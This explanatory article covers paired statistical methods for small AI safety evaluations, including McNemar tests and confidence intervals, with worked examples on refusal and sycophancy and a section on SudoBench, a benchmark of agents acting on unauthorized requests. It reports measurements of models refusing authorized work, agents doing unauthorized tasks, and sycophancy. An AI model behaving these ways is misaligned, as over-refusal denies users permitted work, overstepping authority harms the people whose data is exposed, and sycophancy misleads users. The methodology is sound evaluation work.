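# Paired statistical methods for measuring behavior change in small safety evaluations

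## Background: comparing two runs of the same test

A safety evaluation of a language model usually applies a scoring rule to the model's responses to a list of prompts and reports the result as a percentage. Researchers often run the same list twice, for example before and after new training, with and without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), or before and after the user objects to an answer. They report the difference between the two percentages. Many of these lists hold only a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, so chance alone can produce a difference of several percentage points. Paired statistical methods help judge whether chance explains the difference by comparing the two outcomes for each prompt instead of the overall percentages.

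### The two-by-two table

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has 100 harmful requests that its model ought to refuse. Each request is an item, the general word for one prompt or scenario in a test set. The model refuses 90 items before a round of training and 80 after it. Sorting the items by both outcomes gives four counts:

| | Refuses after | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses before** | 76 | 14 (*b*) |
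| **Answers before** | 4 (*c*) | 6 |

An item whose outcome differs between the two runs is a flip, which statisticians call a discordant pair. Here *b* is the number of flips from refusal to answer and *c* the number from answer to refusal. The choice of letters is arbitrary, so an analysis has to state it. With N items, the net change is (*b* − *c*)/N, or 10 percentage points, which is the gap between 90% and 80%. The flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/N, or 18%. The flip rate can be high even when the net change is zero. If 25 items flipped each way, the refusal rate would stay the same, but the model would treat half the items differently.

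The 82 items that did not flip affect the size of the change in percentage points, but not the evidence for its direction. An item that the model refuses in both runs adds one to both totals, and an item that it answers in both runs adds nothing to either, so neither affects the difference between the totals. The evidence for direction comes from the other 18 items, which split 14 to 4. If the same 18 flips occurred in a list of 1,000 items, the net change would shrink from 10 points to 1, but the evidence that refusals became rarer would be just as strong.

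In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip when checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and removed the questions whose score never changed. This cut the list almost in half, but the remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one compressed version produced.

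### The variance of a paired difference

The formula for the uncertainty follows from a simple scoring. Give each item the value +1 if it flipped in direction *b*, −1 if it flipped in direction *c*, and 0 if it did not flip. The average of these values is the net change, (*b* − *c*)/N. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the average square is (*b* + *c*)/N. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the variance of a mean of N independent values is smaller again by a factor of N. That gives

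variance of the net change = [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/N] / N²

For the 100 requests, the variance of the estimate is (18 − 1)/10,000, or 0.0017. Its square root, 4.1 percentage points, is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

The more familiar formula is for two separate groups. As a statistics chapter from The BMJ describes it, you square the two standard errors, add them, and take the square root. With rates p₁ and p₂, the variance of the difference is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/N, which here is (0.09 + 0.16)/100 = 0.0025, giving a standard error of 5.0 points. That would be right if the developer had used 100 requests before training and a different 100 after it, but it overstates the noise when both runs use the same list. Some requests are so blatant that the model nearly always refuses them, and having many of those on the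 list raises both rates together, so it cannot explain a gap between them.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, and pairing does not correct for dependence between items. For example, five wordings of one harmful request carry less information than five different requests.

The paired approach goes back to McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (*Psychometrika*, 1947). McNemar's test checks whether flips in the two directions are equally likely, and its original statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), uses only the flips. Evaluators of language models took up paired analysis much later, and they usually cite Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It recommends reporting standard errors; widening them when questions come in related groups; reducing noise by asking each question several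 times or by using the model's answer probabilities directly; comparing two models on their question-by-question differences; and working out beforehand how small a difference the test could detect. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the correction for groups tripled the standard error. Miller does not mention McNemar's test, but for yes-or-no scores the paper's paired standard error is the standard error formula above with N(N − 1) in place of N². Kübler and colleagues later applied McNemar's test to compressed language models.

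### When pairing helps

The paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus 2/N times the covariance of the two outcomes. Pairing therefore helps whenever the model tends to refuse the same items in both runs. The two percentages alone don't determine how much it helps. All three rows below show a fall from 90% to 80% on 100 items, with an unpaired standard error of 5.0 points.

| *b* | *c* | Flip rate | Correlation between runs | Paired standard error |
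|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.67 | 3.0 points |
| 14 | 4 | 18% | 0.33 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 30% | −0.17 | 5.4 points |

The first two rows are closer to what evaluators see in practice. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of different frontier models on popular benchmarks. If two models have similar scores, pairing then removes 30% to 70% of the variance. Two versions of one model can be even more strongly correlated. Kübler and colleagues give an accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10% as typical for compressed models. With those figures, the unpaired formula makes the standard error 2.2 times too large, so an evaluator who used it would dismiss real losses as noise.

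In the third row, pairing gives a larger standard error than the unpaired formula because the model now refuses every request it used to answer, while 20 others have gone the opposite way. An intervention that reshuffles behavior could do this. The paired figure is still correct, and the unpaired formula understates the standard error. Pairing also gains little when each answer is close to a coin toss, because the two runs are then almost uncorrelated even on the same prompt. Readers can't apply pairing to a publication that gives only the two rates, because they can't recover *b* and *c* from them.

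### Null hypothesis, p-value, confidence interval, power

A null hypothesis is the claim of no change that a test is designed to refute. For paired outcomes, the null hypothesis is that a flip is equally likely in either direction, so 18 flips should split about 9 to 9.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Eighteen fair coin tosses have a 0.031 probability of splitting 14 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction. This p-value is not the probability that the training had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, though Kübler and colleagues remark that this threshold has no deeper meaning. The p-value depends heavily on how many flips occur in each direction. In the other two rows of the table, the same fall from 90% to 80% has a p-value of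 0.002 with 10 flips in one direction and none in the other, and 0.099 with 20 in one direction and 10 in the other.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest version is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.9 to 18.1 points for the 100 requests. The data are therefore compatible with either a trivial or a serious loss of refusals. This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. Better tests and intervals exist for small sets, and the choice among them can change the conclusion.

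Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a stated size. If the true net change is 10 points and the true flip rate is 18%, a test on 100 items at the 0.05 threshold has a power of about 65%, by the usual large-sample approximation. About one in three such evaluations would miss the change, and researchers might well report that training had left refusals intact. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example's stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 per question, but Miller uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the number to about 727, which is still well above the size of many safety test sets.

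### Which items, and which answers

Chance affects a net change in two ways. The first is through the choice of test items, because another 100 equally suitable harmful requests would have given a different result. The second is run-to-run variation, in which the same model answers the same prompt differently under the same condition. For example, a model may refuse a request with probability 0.9 before training and 0.7 after it, but a single run of each version records only one answer from each. This variation persists even when developers switch off deliberate randomness, because of rounding errors in the computation.

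For a paired comparison the two parts add up:

variance of the net change = [variance across items of the true change + average run-to-run variance of the two answers] / N

Adding items shrinks both parts, but adding runs per item shrinks only the second, run-to-run variation. Repetition therefore helps more with paired differences, where most of the spread in difficulty between problems cancels, than with single scores, where that spread dominates. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured single scores for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each, and calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around the median model's score by at most 14%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired differences and found that run-to-run variation is typically the larger part. On a set of 164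 programming problems, Wang found that averaging over repeated answers lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Both studies used tests of correct answers. Wang notes that other kinds of evaluation may behave differently, and refusal or honesty scores could well do so.

One run per condition cannot separate lasting changes from chance variation between runs. The 14 flips toward answering might all be lasting changes, or a few might be lasting and the rest borderline requests that happened to get a different response this time. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item were enough for a usable estimate of the split between the two.

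### Does the choice of items matter if only these items matter?

Statisticians disagree about whether the error bar should include the first kind of luck. The disagreement is sharpest for a model that always gives the same answer to the same request. Repeating the test on the 100 requests would then show a net change of 10 points every time. An evaluator who cares only about those requests could call that figure exact, but one who wants to know about harmful requests in general would still attach a standard error of 4.1 points.

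Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, defends treating the items as fixed when reporting on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection. In these cases, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the variation between them is not sampling noise. Miller instead assumes that the questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population, because the aim is to learn about an underlying skill. Wang argues that ignoring the choice of questions is appropriate only when those particular questions are the goal, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or a set of important unsolved problems.

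When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs of each problem as if they were independent, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems themselves. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the test's own problems "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on new problems "generalized accuracy," and leaves the choice between them to the evaluator. Some pairs of models in the agency's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

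Psycholinguists had a version of this argument after H. H. Clark (1973) criticized researchers for treating the words and sentences in their experiments as the only ones of interest. Lecture slides by Schuurman (2011) summarize a later reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that experimenters do not in practice pick items at random and that carefully matching items between conditions removes much of the bias. A before-and-after test has the best possible matching, since each item is compared with itself. But training can still affect some items more than others, so a new list of items could give a different result.

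The population view has its own weakness, since hardly any list of test items is a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from a website and concede that treating them as a random sample is an idealization. Safety researchers often write their prompts by hand or keep the ones that caused trouble for earlier models. A standard error accounts for chance variation from random sampling but not for bias in how the items were selected.

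An evaluator with one run per condition can use the paired formula under either view. For a claim about the fixed list, the formula is conservative because it includes variance from sampling items, which the claim does not need. Ye shows the same for single scores, where intervals with a finite-sample guarantee for sampled problems remain valid for fixed problems but are wider than necessary. Narrowing them requires repeated runs, and the narrower interval supports only a claim about the fixed list. That is enough to check whether a model still refuses 100 requests named in a contract, but the question of whether training has weakened its refusals is nearly always about requests that are not on the list.

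## A worked test on 50 sycophancy items

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false claim because the user seems sure of it. Suppose a developer writes 50 prompts in which a user states a false belief, and runs the model on them before and after training meant to reduce sycophancy. This example and its numbers are invented.

The model gives 20 sycophantic answers (40%) before the training and 13 (26%) after it. Eleven items improve, so *b* = 11, and four get worse, so *c* = 4. The model's answers are sycophantic both times on nine items and neither time on 26. The net change is a reduction of 14 percentage points, and the flip rate is 30%. The calculations below assume every label is correct, since errors by the judge need a separate correction.

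### Three versions of McNemar's test

If the training pushed answers in neither direction, the 15 flips would behave like 15 tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4. Of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of tosses, 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 = 1,941 have four heads or fewer, or 5.9%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.118, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

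The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 11 to 4 in the observed direction has a probability of 1,365/32,768, or 0.042. Subtracting half of that from each tail lowers the p-value from 0.118 to 0.077.

This adjustment exists because flips come in whole numbers. With 15 flips, a split of 11 to 4 has an exact p-value of 0.118 and a split of 12 to 3 has one of 0.035, with no possible value in between. A developer who calls results significant below 0.05 will therefore raise a false alarm in only 3.5% of cases with 15 flips, instead of the intended 5%. Five flips in the same direction have an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, and six have one of 0.031, so the exact test needs at least six flips to give a significant result, while the mid-p test needs at least five.

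The asymptotic version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. Its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 49/15 = 3.27, which gives a p-value of 0.071. With this version, four flips in one direction are enough for significance, even though four fair coins all land the same way one time in eight. Some textbooks add a "continuity correction," subtracting 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* before squaring, which raises the p-value to 0.121, close to the exact result.

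An unpaired z-test, which treats the two runs as if they used different prompts, gives a p-value of 0.137. None of these results is significant. But a developer who decided after seeing the data to test only for a reduction and to use mid-p could report a p-value of 0.038, so developers have to choose the test before they see the results.

### The same totals with different flips

The unpaired test would give a p-value of 0.137 for any data with 20 sycophantic answers before and 13 after, but the paired tests' p-values also depend on how many items changed. Fourteen tables have those totals, because the number of items that worsened can be anything from 0 to 13, and the number that improved is always seven higher. Here are five of them, along with the Bonett-Price interval, a paired confidence interval explained below.

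| Improved (*b*) | Worsened (*c*) | Exact p | Mid-p | Asymptotic p | Bonett-Price 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.8 to 24.2 points |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.4 to 26.5 points |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.052 | −0.7 to 27.6 points |
| 11 | 4 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.071 | −1.6 to 28.6 points |
| 20 | 13 | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.223 | −8.5 to 35.5 points |

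In the top row, training eliminated seven sycophantic answers and caused no new ones. In the bottom row, it changed the model's behavior on 33 of the 50 items. All 20 items that had drawn sycophantic answers stopped doing so, but 13 others started. The net fall is seven items in both rows, so we cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether it is significant.

The choice of test matters for only one of the fourteen tables, the one with 9 and 2, where the difference is significant under every test except the exact test. In the developer's own case, with 11 and 4, all three tests give the same result.

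### Which version to use

The table with 9 and 2 also shows that the mid-p test's false-alarm risk can exceed 5%. Eleven fair coins split at least that unevenly 6.5% of the time, so a developer who uses mid-p and happens to get 11 flips has a 6.5% risk of a false alarm. The risk is 7.0% with 8 flips and 3.5% with 15. The mid-p test relies on these higher and lower risks averaging out, whereas the exact test guarantees a risk of at most 5% for any number of flips.

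Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the tests' false-alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates and five strengths of association between the two outcomes. They added up the probabilities of all possible tables, so their figures contain no simulation noise. With 35 to 60 pairs, the average false-alarm rate was 2.1% for the exact test, 3.7% for mid-p and 4.4% for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test stayed below 5% in every scenario. The asymptotic test exceeded 5% in 29% of them, but never went above 5.4%.

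A test with a low false-alarm rate also misses more real changes. To detect a true difference of 25 points with 80% power, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs, compared with 43 for mid-p and 42 for the asymptotic test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact test and the continuity-corrected one "in any situation." They recommend mid-p generally, and the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept small violations of the 5% limit. One of their medical examples, with a sample even smaller than the sycophancy test's, followed 21 children who had a stem cell transplant. Over-reactive airways appeared in seven and disappeared in one. The p-value is 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p.

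More recent simulations with data made to resemble language model evaluations support the same conclusion. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found average false-alarm rates of 1.0% for the exact test and 1.9% for mid-p on synthetic yes-or-no scores, with 28% and 33% power to detect small to moderate real differences. Mid-p's false-alarm rate reached 7.7% in its worst scenario, but some of the excess over 5% must be noise, because Arawjo ran only 300 simulated comparisons per scenario and even the exact test, whose true rate cannot exceed 5%, reached 5.3%.

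The choice of test matters less with larger sets. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 items and found that the exact, mid-p, asymptotic and continuity-corrected tests all had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of 5%, but the exact and continuity-corrected tests lost about 3 points of power. The tests can still disagree on a borderline result, even with thousands of items. On the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.049 on the asymptotic test and 0.054 on the exact test.

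The exact test guarantees a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, whatever the data look like. An auditor who must promise that rate has a reason to accept the test's loss of power. Most developers do not need the guarantee, and mid-p suits them better, but software does not always offer mid-p. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test below 25 flips and the continuity-corrected test above that. Fagerland and colleagues reject both versions.

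### Six intervals for one reduction

The developer also needs a confidence interval, because the p-value of 0.077 doesn't measure how large the reduction might be. Again, there are several ways to compute the interval.

| Method | How it works | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Wald | Net change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | −0.7 to 28.7 points |
| Bonett-Price | Add two imaginary items, one flip in each direction, then use the Wald formula | −1.6 to 28.6 points |
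| Newcombe | Compute an interval for each rate, then combine them, allowing for their correlation | −1.3 to 28.4 points |
| Tango | Keep every possible net change that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject | −1.3 to 29.3 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | Redraw 50 items from the 50, with repeats, thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the net changes | 0 to 28 points |
| Bayesian | Start from a prior, update it on the data, and take the middle 95% of the result | −1.4 to 27.5 points |

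The Wald interval uses the variance formula for a paired difference. The variance is (15 − 49/50)/50² = 0.0056, so the standard error is 7.5 points and the margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 14.7 points. The Bonett-Price calculation is the same with *b* = 12, *c* = 5 and N = 52. The interval's center moves from 14 points to 7/52, or 13.5 points, and the standard error rises to 7.7 points.

The two imaginary items hardly affect the result here, but they matter a great deal when few items flip. If no item had flipped, the Wald formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which would wrongly imply that 50 items can prove the training had no effect. The Bonett-Price interval would run from −5.3 to 5.3 points. The bootstrap has the same weakness as the Wald formula because it can only reuse items in the sample, so if no item has worsened, no redrawn sample can contain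 a worsened item.

The Bayesian row uses a prior that treats every way of dividing the probability among the four cells of the table as equally likely. It gives a 96.2% probability that the training reduced sycophancy on prompts of this kind. The remaining 3.8% is exactly half of the mid-p value of 0.077, and under this prior the same relationship holds whenever *b* and *c* differ. A p-value is still not the probability that a treatment failed, but here half the mid-p value equals that probability for anyone who accepts the prior. A developer with good reason to expect the training to work, or to fail, would start from a different prior and get a different answer.

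An interval and a test can disagree. With 10 improved and 3 worsened, the Wald interval runs from 0.4 to 27.6 points and excludes zero, but all three versions of McNemar's test give p-values above 0.05. This happens because McNemar's statistic divides by the variance that would hold if there were no change, while the Wald formula subtracts a term for the observed change, which makes its variance smaller. The Bonett-Price interval and the mid-p test agree on significance for all fourteen tables with totals of 20 and 13. Arawjo recommends this combination for small sets, partly because the main alternative to mid-p disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often.

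### How often the intervals cover the truth

Researchers use simulation to check how often a 95% interval contains the true value. They fix a true value, generate many datasets from it and compute an interval for each. The proportion of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues tested interval coverage on simulated sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. In each experiment they drew 100 sets of true values and generated 200 datasets from each set at each size, for a total of 80,000. For paired comparisons they drew the two models' success rates at random between 0 and 1, along with a correlation that was usually positive. The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals fell far short of their stated coverage on small sets. In a simpler experiment with a single model, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time,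 even with 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian paired method, which came close to its stated coverage at every size.

That test favored the Bayesian method because the researchers had drawn the true values from the same distribution the method used as its prior. Under that condition, a correctly computed Bayesian interval always has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and fixed success rates. The Bayesian and paired normal intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian intervals did better as the gap between the models grew. The comparison did not include Newcombe, Tango or Bonett-Price intervals for paired data, so it does not show whether a developer needs Bayesian methods or only something better than the Wald formula.

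Arawjo's simulations include all of these. The synthetic data cover success rates from 2% to 98% and a range of correlations, plus some cases in which nearly all flips go one way. The real data are random subsets of large benchmarks, with the full benchmark's result taken as the truth.

| Interval | Synthetic, 50 items | Synthetic, 100 items | Worst synthetic case | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
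| Percentile bootstrap | 82.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% | 95.5% |
| Newcombe | 97.6% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Tango | 96.6% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Bonett-Price | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Bayesian (Bowyer and colleagues) | 97.3% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 96.2% |

On the synthetic data, none of the bootstrap variants that Arawjo tried reached 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no scores, even with 100 items. On the real data, the ordinary bootstrap covered only 83% with 15 items and 93.5% with 50, but it reached 95% with 100. The difference probably comes from the one-sided synthetic cases. In one of them, 90% of items succeed under both conditions, 8% flip in one direction and none flip in the other. With 50 such items, the Wald interval contains the true 8-point change about 91% of the time and the Bonett-Price interval about 98%. Most of the Wald interval's misses come from samples with zero or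 one flip, where it is far too narrow.

Such cases may be uncommon in benchmarks of general ability, but they are easy to imagine in safety testing. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to improve, so almost any flip after new training will be toward answering. The bootstrap's good performance on real benchmarks is therefore less reassuring for developers of safety tests than for others.

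Arawjo also ran a small demonstration on real data. He tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets with a small language model on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets to simulate a small test. The prompt with the highest score was not the best one 43% of the time. The bootstrap's 95% intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in 88% of draws, and those from a more elaborate version called BCa did so in only 82%. The Bonett-Price intervals, widened to allow for all 28 comparisons between prompts, were very conservative and ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when each draw had 80 tickets.

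#### The dispute over the Bayesian method

Arawjo reports that the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues performs worse above about 125 items, and prefers Bonett-Price for its speed, better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms. In the same simulations, a Bayesian test for yes-or-no scores had a false-alarm rate of 3.8% with 50 synthetic items and 9.4% with 100. The rate was 31% in its worst scenario on real data, which is far too high to be simulation noise.

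One plausible reason the method gets worse with more data is the way Bowyer and colleagues compute the interval. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of success rates and correlation from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. As the number of items grows, fewer combinations fit, so the interval depends on only a few draws. If that is the cause, the fault is in the computation and more draws would fix it. The simple prior used for the 50-item example would avoid the problem because it allows direct sampling from the updated distribution.

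For a set of 50 items, the dispute matters little in practice. The Bayesian and Bonett-Price intervals contained the true value in 97.3% and 97.5% of the synthetic cases of that size, respectively. Their lowest coverage in any scenario was 89.0% and 91.7%, but part of that gap is noise, because even a method with exactly 95% coverage would show some results near 91% across hundreds of scenarios with 300 datasets each. Bonett-Price is simple enough to compute by hand, while the Bayesian approach extends more easily to complicated designs, such as several questions about one passage.

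#### Is the normal approximation always bad?

Bowyer and colleagues write that tests and intervals based on the normal approximation are equally unreliable with little data. The results of Fagerland and colleagues do not fit that claim. In their study, the asymptotic McNemar test never had a false-alarm rate above 5.4%, even with as few as 10 pairs. This is because the test only has to be accurate when flips in both directions are equally likely, and the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin follows a bell curve quite closely. An interval must also be accurate when the true change is large and nearly all flips go one way. The distribution is then lopsided, and samples with few flips give too small a standard error. This also fits Bowyer and colleagues' finding that, with fixed success rates, the paired normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one until the models differed.

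The Newcombe, Tango and Bonett-Price intervals all use the normal approximation at some point, but they work better than the Wald formula because they don't calculate the standard error directly from the raw sample. A developer can therefore follow the warning against simple normal intervals on small sets and still use standard statistics.

### Intervals or a threshold

Arawjo favors reporting intervals ahead of p-values, and the 50-item example shows why. The Bonett-Price interval shows that the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in sycophancy to a fall of 28.6 points, which would remove most of the sycophancy. A reader who saw only "not significant, p = 0.077" could conclude that the training did nothing. In large sets, a p-value can have the opposite effect and make a small difference look important. The HellaSwag gap of 0.46 points is significant on one test, but few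 users would notice it.

Intervals help only if readers know which kind they are seeing. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, an essay for practitioners, Arawjo objects to the common habit of drawing error bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as near-certain. In the sycophancy example, the bar would run from 6.5 to 21.5 points and exclude zero, even though the result is not significant in any of the tests above. Even proper 95% intervals can encourage what data visualization researchers call the cliff effect, in which viewers treat values just inside the interval as possible and values just outside as ruled out. Checking only whether the interval contains zero amounts to running a significance test.

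The case for a threshold is that some decisions are yes or no. The developer must either release the retrained model or keep the old one, and an interval from −1.6 to 28.6 points does not settle which. A threshold stated before the test limits how often the developer will be wrong in the long run and makes it harder to find a favorable reading afterward. Kotawala proposes that evaluators state both a false-alarm rate and a power, usually 5% and 80%, and report whether the test set is large enough to meet them for a gap of the observed size. By that standard, the sycophancy test needs more than twice as many items as the 50 it has.

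The developer could also set a threshold for the size of the effect instead of the p-value. It could decide in advance that the training is worthwhile only if it reduces sycophancy by at least 5 points, and release the new model only if the whole confidence interval lies above that. The observed result, with 11 items improved and 4 worsened, would fail this test. The cleanest of the fourteen tables, with seven improved and none worsened, would also fail, because its Bonett-Price interval starts at 2.8 points even though its exact p-value is 0.016.

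## How many items are needed: an agent benchmark with 45 per comparison

The 50-item sycophancy test found a 14-point reduction that was not significant. The developer could have foreseen this risk by calculating beforehand what size of change 50 items can detect. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a calculation for a safety benchmark that uses 45 items per comparison.

### What SudoBench measures

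SudoBench tests whether AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email, respect limits on who may ask for what. Each item is a pair of nearly identical scenarios. In one item, a user asks the agent to read a memo and carry out its action items, which include emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. A verified colleague wrote the memo in the first scenario, and an unverified outsider wrote it in the second. The agent passes the item only if it sends the email in the first scenario and not in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

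The 135 items form three families of 45. In the "source-label" family, a document's author changes, as in the memo example. In the "confused deputy" family, the user either has or lacks permission for the action. In the "scope-check" family, a document from a verified colleague contains a request that the session's permissions either allow or forbid.

Siu and colleagues ran ten models under four conditions: no information about authorization, a label naming each document's source, a list of permissions, and both the label and the list. Without any information, the two halves look identical to the model, so it can pass only if it happens to answer the same input in two different ways. The average pass rate was 5.8% without the information and 49.3% with both the label and the list. Nearly all the gain came from refusing unauthorized requests, which rose from 40% to 86%. Completion of authorized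 requests rose only from 61% to 63%.

Each statistical test compares one model's results on one family with and without a given kind of information. There are 90 such comparisons, each with 45 items. Siu and colleagues score each comparison three ways (both halves, authorized half, unauthorized half), which gives 270 exact McNemar tests, of which 136 are significant at the 0.05 level.

### What 45 items can detect

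The minimum detectable change is the smallest true net change that a test detects with a stated power, here 80%. Siu and colleagues calculate it for each possible number of flips among the 45 items:

| Flips | Smallest significant gap between *b* and *c* | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | none |
| 6 | 6 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 8 | 18.5 points |
| 15 | 9 | 22.9 points |
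| 20 | 10 | 26.6 points |
| 30 | 12 | 33.3 points |
| 45 | 15 | 42.4 points |

The main effects in SudoBench are much larger than these values. The permission list, for example, raised the average pass rate in the confused deputy family from 4.9% to 51.8%. Forty-five items are more than enough to detect effects of that size, but too few to rule out a 10-point fall in any one model's completion of authorized requests.

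The table treats the number of flips as known, so it overstates the test's power at the planning stage. If the true flip rate is 6 in 45 and every flip goes the same way, 43% of experiments would by chance produce fewer than the six flips the exact test requires, so the power is 57%, not 80%. Reaching 80% power with 45 items requires a true change of about 17 percentage points, even if no item flips the other way.

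Comparisons with five flips or fewer can still rule out large effects. Siu and colleagues call them "statistically uninformative," but that is true only of the significance test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had no flips in the confused deputy family when it received source labels. The Bonett-Price interval for that result runs from −5.9 to 5.9 points, which rules out effects as large as those found elsewhere in the benchmark. Comparisons with many flips are less sensitive, because the minimum detectable change rises with the number of flips.

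A low flip count can also come from the scoring. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received source labels in the scope-check family, it completed 14 more authorized requests and refused 12 fewer unauthorized ones. The labels made it more willing to act in general. Only two items flipped on the combined score, because a model that switches from refusing both requests in an item to completing both fails the item each time.

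### The noise fraction and nine fragile results

Siu and colleagues also report a "noise fraction" for each comparison, which is the smaller of *b* and *c* divided by their sum. It is 0 if all flips go one way and 0.5 if they split evenly. With source labels in the confused deputy family, MiMo v2.5 Pro gained eight items and lost seven. The net change is 2.2 points, but a third of the items flipped and the noise fraction is 0.47. The source label is irrelevant to the right answer in this family, so chance variation between runs may well explain most of those flips. In other cases, flips in the minority direction could reflect real harm to performance on particular items, and the noise fraction can't be used to separate that from chance.

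In each comparison, the model got *b* items right only with the added information and *c* items right only without it, so *b* + *c* items flipped. Of the 136 significant results, 127 are at least as large as the minimum detectable change for their number of flips. Siu and colleagues advise caution with the other nine.

| Model | Family | Information added | Score | *b* | *c* | Net change | Minimum detectable | p |
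|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Source-label | Permissions | Both halves | 8 | 1 | +15.6 | 16.3 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | Source-label | Both | Both halves | 11 | 2 | +20.0 | 22.0 | 0.022 |
| Grok 4.20 | Scope-check | Both | Both halves | 12 | 3 | +20.0 | 22.9 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Source-label | Permissions | Authorized | 1 | 8 | −15.6 | 16.3 | 0.039 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Source-label | Permissions | Authorized | 4 | 14 | −22.2 | 25.9 | 0.031 |
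| MiMo v2.5 Pro | Source-label | Both | Authorized | 1 | 8 | −15.6 | 16.3 | 0.039 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | Scope-check | Both | Authorized | 10 | 2 | +17.8 | 19.7 | 0.039 |
| Grok 4.20 | Source-label | Both | Unauthorized | 9 | 1 | +17.8 | 18.5 | 0.021 |
| Grok 4.20 | Scope-check | Permissions | Unauthorized | 8 | 1 | +15.6 | 16.3 | 0.039 |

The three negative results are the benchmark's only significant drops in the completion of authorized requests. The evidence that extra information makes a particular model refuse legitimate work is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it stops models from doing unauthorized work.

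### Connor's formula

A developer planning a test doesn't yet know the number of flips and has to assume a flip rate. The usual formula comes from a 1987 article by R. J. Connor in the journal *Biometrics*. Here *f* is the true flip rate and *d* is the true net change, both as proportions.

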